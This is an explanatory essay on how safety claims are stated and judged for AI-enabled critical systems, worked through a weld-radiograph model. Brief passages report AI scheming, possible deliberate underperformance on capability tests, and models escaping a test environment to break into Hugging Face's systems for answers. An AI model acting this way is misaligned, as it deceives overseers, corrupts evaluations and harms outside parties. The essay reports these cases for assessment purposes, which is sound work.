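# Safety Claims in the Assessment of AI-Enabled Critical Systems

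## What a safety claim is and why assessment begins with one

A safety claim is a true-or-false statement that a given system, in a given use and under given conditions, is safe to a stated level. Safety engineers write such claims about critical systems, whose failure could kill or injure people, destroy property or damage the environment. Examples include reactor protection, railway signalling and aircraft controls. Some critical systems now contain AI. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) discusses a model that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. Taking the patient off too early or too late does harm.

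Before an AI-enabled critical system goes into use, somebody needs reasons to decide whether it is safe enough. Engineers call those reasons assurance. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", and a note adds that assurance is by definition about a claim. Stroud (2026) starts from the same definition in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, a set of slides from the British safety consultancy Adelard. Under this definition, assurance applies to a statement about the model or the software, although people commonly speak of having assurance of the model or the software in general. An assessor has nothing to check until someone writes that statement down.

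### The basic terms, and a kettle

An electric kettle can illustrate the other terms. Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment, in this case a house fire. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as the heating element still being on after the kettle has boiled dry. Risk is the severity of the harm combined with its probability.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary has no separate entry for "hazard". It uses the wider terms "risk source" and "dangerous condition" because it also covers security and financial loss. Its definition of a dangerous condition makes explicit, as the everyday word "hazard" does not, that the state of a system leads to loss only in combination with some state of its surroundings. A dry kettle may burn the house down if it is under a curtain, but on a bare stone worktop it may only ruin itself. The term "system" is also broad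 and includes the people and procedures that the equipment needs to work.

"This kettle is safe" is too vague to check. The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition says a claim limits both the value of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about that value, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Using invented numbers, the kettle's maker might write that over five years of household use, with the lid closed, this model will start a fire by boiling dry in no more than one boil in five million. The property is the frequency of fires, and the sentence includes a limit, a time period and conditions. A full version would also include the maker's confidence in the figure.

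An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The kettle has a switch that turns the element off when steam reaches it. If the switch sticks, the water boils away, the element overheats, and a separate cutout should then break the circuit. Suppose that in bench tests the switch sticks once in 10,000 boils, and the cutout fails once in every 1,000 times the element overheats. Multiplying the two rates gives one fire in ten million boils, well within the limit.

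That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and limescale from hard water can clog both parts. If the cutout fails in one of a hundred cases in which the switch has stuck, the figure becomes one in a million and the claim is false, although every test result is still correct. The argument also leaves out the case where someone switches the kettle on empty. An empty kettle makes no steam, so only the cutout protects the house.

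Evidence is the data to which the argument refers. The standard lists the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. Whether data count as evidence therefore depends on the claim. A stopwatch test showing that the kettle boils a litre in three minutes may be good data, but it has no bearing on a claim about fires.

Yuan and Kelly describe the same progression for a device that emits radiation. The people concerned first agree on the goal that the device must not harm anyone. The developers turn this goal into the measurable claim that the radiation will never exceed a certain intensity. To support it, they point to a mechanical interlock on the beam and extensive tests of that interlock.

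A safety case documents the claims, arguments and evidence about a system's safety. It is called an assurance case if it also covers other properties, such as security. The British defence standard 00-56, which ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) quotes in its guidance for military projects, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe in one particular use and setting. ISO/IEC/IEEE are stricter, at least on paper, and require an assurance case to give a sound argument, one whose premises are all true and whose conclusion necessarily follows from them.

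Hardly any real safety case could pass that test. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out that most safety arguments are inductive, so the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it. Kaas and Habli describe a safety claim with a good case behind it as fallible knowledge, which may turn out to be mistaken.

They also hold that a safety claim is descriptive. An assessor can check whether a lift's cables can bear a hundred times its heaviest load, but deciding whether they ought to bear a thousand times that load is a value judgement, which people make when they set the threshold. In practice the factual question and the value judgement overlap, since assessors can disagree about whether the same test result meets the same threshold. Separating them at least lets an assessor see whether a dispute is about the cables or about the standard they have to meet.

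### How British law came to ask for safety cases

For a long time British safety law prescribed in detail what employers had to do. By the early 1970s, in Stroud's account, two hundred years of reacting to events had produced a "plethora of prescriptive rules and regulations" that were hard to keep up to date with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead made safety a required goal and did not tie the duty to any particular technology. It left the choice of means to the duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for the safety of the system in use.

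Many duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 require an organisation to do something "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, an organisation prosecuted for breaching such a duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Hansard (1975) records that one member of Parliament wanted to move this burden to the prosecution and that the minister, Harold Walker, refused. Walker answered that defendants would already have considered what means were practicable, because their duty required it. A safety case is in effect a written record of that thinking, made before an accident and open to challenge.

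The idea is older than the Act. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Stroud places the origin later, in Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform where an explosion and fire killed 167 people in 1988. The earlier date looks right, though Piper Alpha explains much of the method's spread. Since the Cullen report, offshore operators have had to submit a safety case showing that they have identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks to people as low as reasonably practicable. Railways adopted safety cases after fatal accidents, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

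Regulators had practical reasons for the change. Kelly (2011) observes that developers know more about their products than the regulator does. Prescriptive rules also often come without the reasoning behind them, so nobody can tell whether they still serve their purpose in a new design. Finally, detailed rules encouraged what Kaas and Habli call "box ticking", where firms focused more on compliance than on their risks.

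The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed that a safety case can itself turn into box ticking. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has shown conclusively that they work. This is a real gap in the evidence for assessment that starts with a claim, so the argument for it rests mostly on reasoning.

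### Safety, specification, security and alignment

A system can do exactly what its designers asked and still hurt someone. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, shows this with two requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car shall position itself in the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, decelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. For a braking driver, that limit means losing about 7 kilometres per hour every second.

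A car that cuts in front of a motorcyclist to reach its turning lane meets the first requirement but breaks the second. A car could meet the second by never changing lanes, but it would be useless. The safety requirement also doesn't protect motorcyclists who are speeding, which is common on real roads. So "the car meets its safety requirements" is a narrower claim than "the car changes lanes safely", and someone has to argue that meeting the requirements is enough to make the lane changes safe.

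Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from its surroundings, often from an adversary. Kaas and Habli distinguish them by intent, treating unintended harm as a matter of safety and malicious harm as a matter of security. The two fields overlap whenever an attack makes a system dangerous. For example, someone who tampers with a medical model's training data has attacked a computer system and also created a hazard for patients.

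Alignment is the effort to make the goals and behaviour of AI systems match human values. Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as a synonym for safety. Values and intentions are things stakeholders want from a system, so alignment belongs with system requirements. A developer who equates safety with meeting those intentions never has to ask what harm the intentions themselves might cause. Even well-meant specifications can create hazards, and finding them takes a separate risk assessment.

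Many AI researchers nevertheless use "safety" to mean alignment or, more broadly, the control of any dangerous ability that a model may have. They do so because the developer of a general-purpose model must decide whether to release it before anyone knows what hospitals, banks or hobbyists will do with it. The developer therefore has no single use to write a claim about, and some harms, such as help with making a biological weapon, do not depend on a particular use. Habli and colleagues call this concern upstream safety and contrast it with downstream safety, which deals with an AI system in a specific context and for a defined purpose. One example of an upstream concern is scheming, where a model knowingly and covertly pursues an objective at odds with its developer's intentions. In a passage that Stroud quotes, Google DeepMind says such behaviour could be very hard to detect and could lead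 to a severe loss of control, so it urges developers to rule out harm from scheming before deployment.

This reasoning is sound for a decision about release, and it fits the engineer's definition better than the dispute over terminology suggests. Khlaaf treats harm as a safety matter whether it comes from what a system is intended to do or from its failure to do it, and a scheming model would be such a failure. But a hospital that has ruled out scheming still does not know whether the model misreads scans. Habli and colleagues therefore treat the argument about a general-purpose model as one part of a larger case about the system that contains it and the setting in which people use it.

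### Starting from a claim, a score or a checklist

Much AI assessment starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with known answers. Suppose a company trains a model to find flaws in radiographs (X-ray images) of pipe welds, and it classifies 97% of 1,000 test images correctly. If 30 of those images show flawed welds, a program that passed every weld would also score 97%, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model can find flaws.

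A better benchmark score would not show whether the model is safe either, because the company has two uses in mind that need different evidence, and the score provides neither kind. In use A, the model is a second reader that checks each radiograph after a human inspector. To support the safety claim for this use, the company needs to know how many of the flaws that inspectors miss are caught by the model, and whether inspectors grow careless once they know that a second reader will follow. In use B, the model works alone, and the plant releases every weld that it does not flag. To support the claim for this use, the company needs to know how many dangerous flaws the model misses when nobody else looks.

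Aviation regulators have long approved particular designs against specific airworthiness requirements rather than certifying aircraft in general. Khlaaf argues that assessors should likewise examine a general-purpose model separately for each intended use, within stated operating conditions. The notes to an interview with Khlaaf on the podcast Computer Says Maybe's *Computer Says Kill* go further and dismiss the AI industry's "safety benchmarks" as a sham. That is too sweeping, because a benchmark could be useful evidence for use B if its images resembled the plant's own welds and it counted missed cracks separately from false alarms. But an assessor needs to know the claim before they can identify such a benchmark.

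Checklists have a longer record and deserve more respect. A good one stores the lessons of past accidents and gives different inspectors the same things to check. Stroud asks whether a car is roadworthy and shows its certificate from the MOT, Britain's annual vehicle test. The car passed in April 2026, but the certificate notes a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp. The certificate may be enough evidence for the claim that the car can manage a short drive that afternoon. But the pass doesn't help support the claim that the car will be safe on a motorway in eleven months' time, for which the nail matters a great deal.

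Standards for critical software can have the same limitation. Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that they typically specify the evidence developers must produce without stating why it should be enough, whereas an assurance case must make that argument explicit. Compliance with standards can still be part of an assurance case. Stroud lists it as one of three strategies, along with showing directly that the system has the properties it needs and searching it for known kinds of fault.

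For a trained model, though, compliance alone is weaker evidence of safety. Rules for good software development assume that engineers can determine what a system does by how they design and build it. As Khlaaf points out, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so a developer can complete every item on the list and still not know how the model will behave on the next radiograph.

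## Stating the system, the use and the conditions

Suppose the company with the weld model offers it to a plant that is about to replace its pipework. The sales sheet gives only one figure, 97% accuracy. An assessor can't yet judge whether the system is safe, because the sheet doesn't state what the model will be used for or what harm could result. The assessor needs a top claim, the claim about the whole system in its use from which all the others follow.

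The model misjudged 30 of the 1,000 test images. Suppose it missed 6 of the 30 flawed welds and raised false alarms on 24 of the 970 sound ones. (All figures in the weld example are invented.) It then catches four flaws in five, a figure the sales sheet omits. The sheet also leaves out which version of the model the company tested, which pipes and X-ray equipment the images came from, whether anyone else looks at the images, and what the plant does with a weld after the model passes it.

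### The parts of a top claim

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard top claim for the US Defense Department. Paraphrased, the claim is that the system, as long as it operates within its defined scope, will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risks at any point from design to disposal.

This wording requires the system to be safe and also to work. A weld model that flagged every weld would miss no cracks, but it would not satisfy the claim, because the plant would have to examine every weld again.

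Most of the effort goes into defining the scope. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists what a scope should contain. The paper is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but the list suits other systems too. The scope should describe in detail the system, including its safeguards, and how people will get access to it. It should state which changes the developer may make under the existing safety case and which require an updated one. It should also give a time limit, such as two years, the assumptions behind the argument, and any excluded uses, such as medical diagnosis.

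Stating the version needs particular care with AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that aircraft software stays frozen after certification. Many AI applications, however, run on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. A claim about "the model" then covers whatever that company is supplying at the time. An owner in this position needs either a contract that fixes the version or a claim that would still hold if the model changed.

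The conditions also have to hold in practice. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer may need to show how it will prevent people from using the system outside the stated scope. If the plant limits its claim to carbon-steel pipe but the software accepts any image, that limit depends on every radiographer remembering it.

### The weld example as two claims

The plant is considering both of the company's intended uses. In use A, a qualified inspector records a verdict on each image before the model checks it. In use B, the model is the only reader. In both uses, a flagged weld gets a second examination, and the example assumes that this examination misses nothing. A real plant would have to defend that assumption, which is made here so that the arithmetic only has to cover dangerous flaws that are never flagged.

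For use A, the top claim might read:

> Over the next twelve months at this plant, with a qualified inspector reading each radiograph of carbon-steel pipe welds 6 to 25 mm thick and version 3.2 of the model then checking it, no more than 10 in every 10,000 welds will enter service with a dangerous flaw.

For use B, it might read:

> Over the next twelve months at this plant, no more than 10 in every 10,000 carbon-steel pipe welds 6 to 25 mm thick will enter service with a dangerous flaw if version 3.2 of the model is the only reader of their radiographs and the plant releases every weld that the model does not flag.

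The limit of 10 is a placeholder, since choosing the limit is a separate decision. "Dangerous flaw" also needs a definition, such as any flaw that the plant's rules require welders to cut out and repair. Suppose that all the flaws in the test images were dangerous by this definition and that the plant's welds have flaws as often as the test images did, so that 300 of every 10,000 welds have a dangerous flaw.

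In use B, a model that misses one flaw in five lets 60 into service, six times the limit. In use A, suppose the inspectors miss one in ten, or 30. If the model catches four in five of those, only 6 get through and the claim is true. But the flaws that inspectors miss are likely to be the faint ones, which may be hard for the model too. If it catches only half of them, 15 get through and the claim is false, even though the 97% score is the same in every case.

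### Absolute, comparative, constrained and capability-limited claims

For use A, the plant might prefer the comparative claim that it will release no more dangerous flaws than it would with inspectors alone. If the model catches half of the 30 flaws the inspectors miss, 15 get through, so this claim is true even though the claim with the fixed limit is false. It could later become false if the inspectors became less careful. If they missed 70 flaws, 35 would get through, which is more than the 30 that got through before the plant bought the model.

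Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims in AI safety cases into types. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose. A comparative claim, which they call marginal, is that it is at least as safe as an earlier version or another system. A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, for instance when authorised employees give the system text from internal sources. One variety, the envelope claim, adds that the system will detect when it has left those limits and then stop, do less or hand over to a person.

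A capability-limited claim depends on the system being unable to do something. The limit may come from outside the model, as when engineers do not connect it to machinery it might misdirect, or from the model itself, which may lack the knowledge or may have learned in training to refuse.

These types overlap, as Lee and colleagues intend. Their example of an absolute claim is that a system is safe for summarising documents in approved business environments, which also limits the task and the place. The two weld claims are constrained claims with an absolute limit on harm.

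Comparative claims need the most caution. Lee and colleagues found that studies often describe an AI system as no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. For example, if inspectors miss one dangerous flaw in ten and a plant can tolerate missing only one in thirty, showing that an AI system is no worse than the inspectors doesn't show that it is safe enough.

### Operational design domains

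In automated driving, a system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which it is designed to work properly. Khlaaf takes the idea from a framework by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, for testing automated vehicles. Typical conditions are road type and weather. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in city streets or in snow. If the domain excludes city streets and snow, the maker need not show that the car can handle them, but must prevent it from driving itself in those conditions.

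For the weld model, the domain would include the steel, the wall thickness and the X-ray equipment. Stainless steel would be outside it, because its coarse grain can cause mottling that looks like flaws in an X-ray image. An experienced radiographer could predict that problem. Other boundaries are harder to find, because Kapusta and colleagues warn that small changes in a model's input can produce chaotic changes in its output. A new detector panel might alter the contrast too slightly for an inspector to notice but enough to change the model's output.

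Khlaaf observes that most algorithm audits examine a system's general properties without specifying the conditions in which it will operate. Khlaaf therefore proposes extending operational design domains from driving to AI in general. The extended version has five categories, which are applied to the weld example in the last column below.

| Category | What it covers | In the weld example |
|---|---|---|
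| Application | The field in which people use the system | Inspection of new pipe welds |
| Users and agents | The people who build, use or oversee the system, and those whose data it uses or whom it judges | Radiographers, inspectors, the people who labelled the training images |
| Vector | The parts and connections through which harm can arise, such as sensors, data, the model and its interface | The X-ray set, the image files, version 3.2, the screen that displays flags |
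| Protected characteristics | Race, sex, disability and other grounds of discrimination | None in the images, but an inspector with poor sight may overlook a small flag on the screen |
| Assets | Data, computing, staff, money and property | The image archive, the pipework |

Assessors look for hazards in each combination of categories, even where they expect none. One of Khlaaf's worked entries covers a skin-cancer classifier used on patients who are not white. The application is health, the vector is training data that under-represents these patients, and the protected characteristic is race. The model could classify a cancer as benign. In another entry, a calculation in a self-driving car's software produces a value that is not a number, the error reaches the speed limit setting, and the car accelerates out of control.

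This version has a different purpose from the original. Road type and weather determine where a car may drive itself. Protected characteristics and assets don't set such limits on a plant's use of a weld model, but they prompt assessors to look for hazards they might otherwise miss. A top claim needs limits on where the system may be used, and most of Khlaaf's categories are more useful later, in the search for hazards.

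### Where the system ends

The two weld claims are about welds that enter service, but the company tested its model on images. An X-ray shows a crack clearly only when the beam runs nearly parallel to it, so some cracks leave no visible mark on the radiograph. The arithmetic above excluded these cracks, which neither the model nor an inspector could find. If the plant defined the system as the model alone, it could make a true claim about how well the model reads images and still put cracked pipes into service.

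Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, draws the system boundary much more widely. It uses the term "AI-modulated system" for the equipment, people and procedures whose behaviour the AI influences, together with earlier work such as preparing the training data. Adelard avoids the more common "AI-enabled" because it suggests a benefit before anyone has shown one. The AI component, meaning the trained model and its immediate software, is one part of this system.

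Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to reach the reliability of conventional software. Its reason is that developers can seldom specify what the component should do with every possible input (if they could, they could build a conventional program instead), and they can't test enough inputs to find out what it will do. Any argument for safety therefore has to depend mainly on the other parts of the system, including whatever would catch the component's errors.

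Putting people inside the boundary is not enough to make a system safe. In Adelard's example, the safety driver in an autonomous car is useful only if they can recognise unsafe driving and take over in time to avoid a crash. The boundary can also be drawn too widely. Adelard lists elements ranging from sensors and cloud computing to regulators and public stakeholders, but notes that not all of them will always be relevant. A workable rule is to include anything the safety argument relies on. For the plant, that includes the second examination, because the arithmetic relied on it being perfect.

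Winther and Fredriksen (2025) go further in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, and argue that a system can be safe even if its AI isn't. They describe a car in which AI runs the adaptive cruise control, to give a smoother ride, while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. If the AI drives too close to a lorry, the collision system brakes. Repeated braking would be a reliability problem for the maker, but the passengers' safety doesn't depend on the AI. Nuclear plants similarly have a trip system that shuts down the reactor independently of the normal controls. Engineers who add AI to the normal controls would have to show that it can't interfere with the trip system, but most of the existing safety argument would still apply.

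Some plants have no independent safety system, and the ordinary control program keeps the process safe. Winther and Fredriksen would keep that program and add a monitor that gives it control whenever the AI lets the process drift out of bounds. The safety case then needs three claims:

1. The monitor will hand over control before the process becomes unsafe.
2. The old program can keep the process safe from that point.
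3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail.

Nobody has to show that the AI makes good decisions, and it can even go on learning while in service.

This is a strong argument for drawing the boundary around the whole system, because it allows a firm claim about a plant whose AI nobody fully understands. The argument works best where a simple device can detect danger in time to act. A missed crack gives no such signal, and the pipe may look normal until it leaks. Use A has another safeguard, the inspector, but Winther and Fredriksen leave the interaction between people and AI out of their paper. In use B, the model is the safety function for every weld it doesn't flag, so a claim about how many flaws the model misses is unavoidable.

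### Whether a general-purpose model can carry a safety claim

Unlike the weld model, a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no single use when its developer releases it. Khlaaf calls the risk of such a model intractable to evaluate unless someone states a use, and wants assessors to examine each intended use separately, as in aviation.

The best argument for this position is that the same error can carry very different risks. If a model gets one factual question in a hundred wrong, the errors may not matter to a novelist, but a pharmacist who relies on a wrong answer may poison a patient. Estimating the severity or probability of harm therefore requires knowing who is asking and what they will do with the answer. Khlaaf adds that even when the same risk appears in several fields, its source and consequences can differ.

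Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Frontier AI developers have borrowed the safety case from industries that start writing it early in the design, for a specific application and environment. The developers tend to write theirs after training and to argue that tests found no dangerous behaviour. That would not be enough in aviation, where safety depends on engineering decisions throughout development and test flights are only part of the argument.

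The developers' best reply is that a scope that excludes cyberattacks protects nobody, because someone who wants to attack a water company won't keep to the approved uses. Buhl and colleagues allow a safety case to cover open-ended use by many people, and they describe the setting by who can access the model and how. They admit that this makes safety hard to demonstrate, because nobody can assess every scenario, and that developers may have to write narrower cases for specific applications instead.

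### Claims about what a model cannot do

Developers can avoid listing every use of a model if they can show that it is unable to cause a particular harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It defines an inability claim as a claim that the model is not capable of some harmful act even without any safeguards. If the claim is true, it answers Khlaaf's objection for that one harm, because no user can get that kind of help from the model, whatever their intentions.

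Goemans and colleagues start from the easiest routes to harm, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In one, a person without technical expertise wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators test this claim with exercises in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system.

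A low score is only weak evidence that a model "cannot" do something. The exercises may not resemble real attacks, and the evaluators may not have brought out everything the model can do, since a web browser, extra software or further training can improve its results dramatically. A model might also underperform on purpose, which Goemans and colleagues thought very unlikely for the models of 2024. The list of attacks may also be incomplete, partly because governments keep some methods secret.

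An inability claim has its own conditions, including the attacker's skill, the target and the tools available to the model, but it doesn't need a list of approved uses. Khlaaf is right that nobody can assess the bare claim that a general-purpose model is safe, but a developer can still meaningfully claim that its model can't help a novice attack a power station. The operators of the plant with the new pipework would learn almost nothing from that claim, because a model that is useless to attackers can still miss cracks.

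Inability claims become harder to make as models improve. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers, most of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and use tests to determine whether a model has crossed them. Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that models would eventually cross such thresholds if progress continued. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that in July 2025 the company decided to treat ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards.

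In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. The inability claim now covers only new weapons, and Anthropic has added safeguards against biological misuse.

Tests can stop providing useful evidence before a model clearly crosses a threshold. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, examines how Anthropic judged the autonomy of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one experimental set-up, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task where a 300-fold speed-up corresponded to about 40 hours of expert work. With the tests close to their ceiling, Anthropic based its decision that the model remained below the next threshold mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on qualitative impressions.

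In cybersecurity, an inability claim may hold for only months. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. The paper also describes a capability test that itself caused harm. OpenAI reported that models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get the solutions to the test.

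Some safety arguments now rely less on a model's inability to cause harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains eight claims about the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how likely the models are to act against human intentions and whether safeguards would limit the damage. One limitation Anthropic lists is that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

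When a developer's safety claim relies on safeguards rather than on the model's inability to cause harm, it has to include the deployment details that an inability claim can omit, including which filters are running, who has access and through what service. The claim would fail if the developer published the model's weights, because anyone with a copy could remove the filters and the developer could not take the copy back.

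## Deciding how safe is safe enough

The two weld claims allowed 10 dangerous flaws in every 10,000 welds, but that number was only a placeholder. If the plant had written 3 or 30 instead, the same test results could have led to a different verdict. Testing can't determine the right number, because it depends on how much harm people will tolerate and what they get in return. Engineers and regulators have several ways of choosing it, which don't always give the same answer.

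### Limits on the risk of death

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. For members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Above these limits, HSE treats a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Below 1 in a million a year, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable. The range in between is the tolerable region, where people accept a risk for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, on the understanding that somebody keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

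HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to people nearby just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit other disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Applying it to one AI model running at a thousand sites, without first checking that it fits, would be just as unwise.

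These limits are less strict than they look. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and 1 in 15,000 mining and quarrying workers died at work. HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite" and calls them guidelines. But ONR, the nuclear regulator, still bases its decisions on the same framework, and in 2025 HSE said it had no intention of changing the principles.

### As low as reasonably practicable

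Below the upper limit, the duty holder still has to reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. HSE applies the same tests as for the duty to act "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act. The duty holder compares the cost of each further precaution with the harm it would prevent, and may reject the precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to that harm. Suppose a machine guard costs £30,000 and would prevent harm valued at £20,000. The guard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the firm would probably have to fit it. The courts have given little guidance on what counts as grossly disproportionate.

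Firms often don't need the calculation. HSE expects them to start with recognised good practice, such as approved codes and published standards, and finds that this controls the risk in most cases. This is harder with AI, because HSE accepts in its guidance that good practice may not exist for new or little-studied hazards. A plant that wants a model to read its radiographs has much less established practice to follow than a plant buying a crane, so it has to compare the options itself.

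The ALARP level also changes as technology improves. If the weld company releases a better version every few months, the plant must keep reconsidering whether to upgrade, but each upgrade changes the system, so evidence gathered on the old version provides weaker support for the safety of the new one.

ALARP can't replace the upper limit. Suppose the best sign reader a carmaker can buy misreads one stop sign in 200. The carmaker may have done everything reasonable and still have a car that drives through stop signs. HSE combines the two tests because weighing costs against benefits alone puts no ceiling on the risk to any one person, while fixed limits tend to rest on worst-case estimates and can lead to spending out of proportion to the benefit.

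### Severity and probability on a grid

Military engineers often rank hazards on a grid. The US Defense Department's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), since amended by the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), has four severity categories. A catastrophic accident could kill or totally disable someone, cause significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A negligible one causes less than $100,000 in losses and no missed working days.

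| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A missed flaw that could burst a steam pipe and kill a worker falls in the first column. If a burst is unlikely but possible over the life of the pipework, the risk is Serious. If the plant makes a burst improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, the risk drops to Medium. The risk cannot drop further unless the plant eliminates the hazard, and the standard does not count training, warnings or protective equipment as elimination.

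*MIL-STD-882E* defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so the grid doesn't determine whether a Medium risk is acceptable.

A grid lets a team rank dozens of hazards in an afternoon, but it is so coarse that one death and five hundred deaths go in the same column. A hazard's probability also depends on whether the team counts one vehicle or the whole fleet. This matters for AI because every vehicle may run the same model and so fail in the same situations. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that minor risks may become intolerable when AI replicates them on a vast scale.

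Choosing the row is even harder. Khlaaf, who recommends the standard as a basis for assessing AI, gives an example in which a language model's biased output harms some groups more than others. The example rates the severity as critical and the probability as occasional, a band that spans a factor of 100, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Khlaaf doesn't say how to estimate the likelihood. When engineers have no data, the standard calls for verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible", so a grid that looks precise may contain little more than opinion.

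### Safety integrity levels

Some equipment, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, exists only to prevent a particular accident. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, sorts such safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how reliable they must be.

Engineers first estimate how often the accident would happen without the safety function. The function then has to reduce that frequency to a level they can tolerate. Suppose a vessel would burst once in 10 years without its valve, and its owner will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The valve has to cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail no more than once in 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

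The table gives the bands for functions that act only occasionally, when something goes wrong, and for functions that run continuously. The last column shows how Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, restate the first set of bands as percentages.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
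| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 90–99% |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 99–99.9% |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 99.9–99.99% |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | Over 99.99% |

A demand on the weld model is a weld with a dangerous flaw. The model misses one in five of these, which is too often even for SIL 1. Its 97% accuracy can't be compared with the figures in the last column, because 946 of its 970 correct answers were for sound welds, which are not demands.

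Even the one-in-five figure applies only to the test images, whereas a SIL target applies to the plant's own welds in use. If faint flaws are more common there than in the test set, the model will fail more often.

A highly accurate model can still fall far short of a safety target when it runs continuously. Suppose a model in a car looks for pedestrians ten times a second and is right 99.99% of the time. It makes 36,000 checks an hour and gets 3.6 of them wrong, whereas SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Most of the errors may be harmless because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, but the carmaker has to demonstrate that separately.

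A SIL also depends on how engineers build the system, because software fails from design mistakes rather than random wear. Higher SILs require more rigorous development methods. Khlaaf points out that many of these methods, including mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, don't carry over to machine learning. A new edition of IEC 61508 is due in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. IEC's summary of the draft mentions a clarification about AI, but the related requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The new edition therefore looks unlikely to give developers a way to claim a SIL for a trained model.

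### Misses and false alarms

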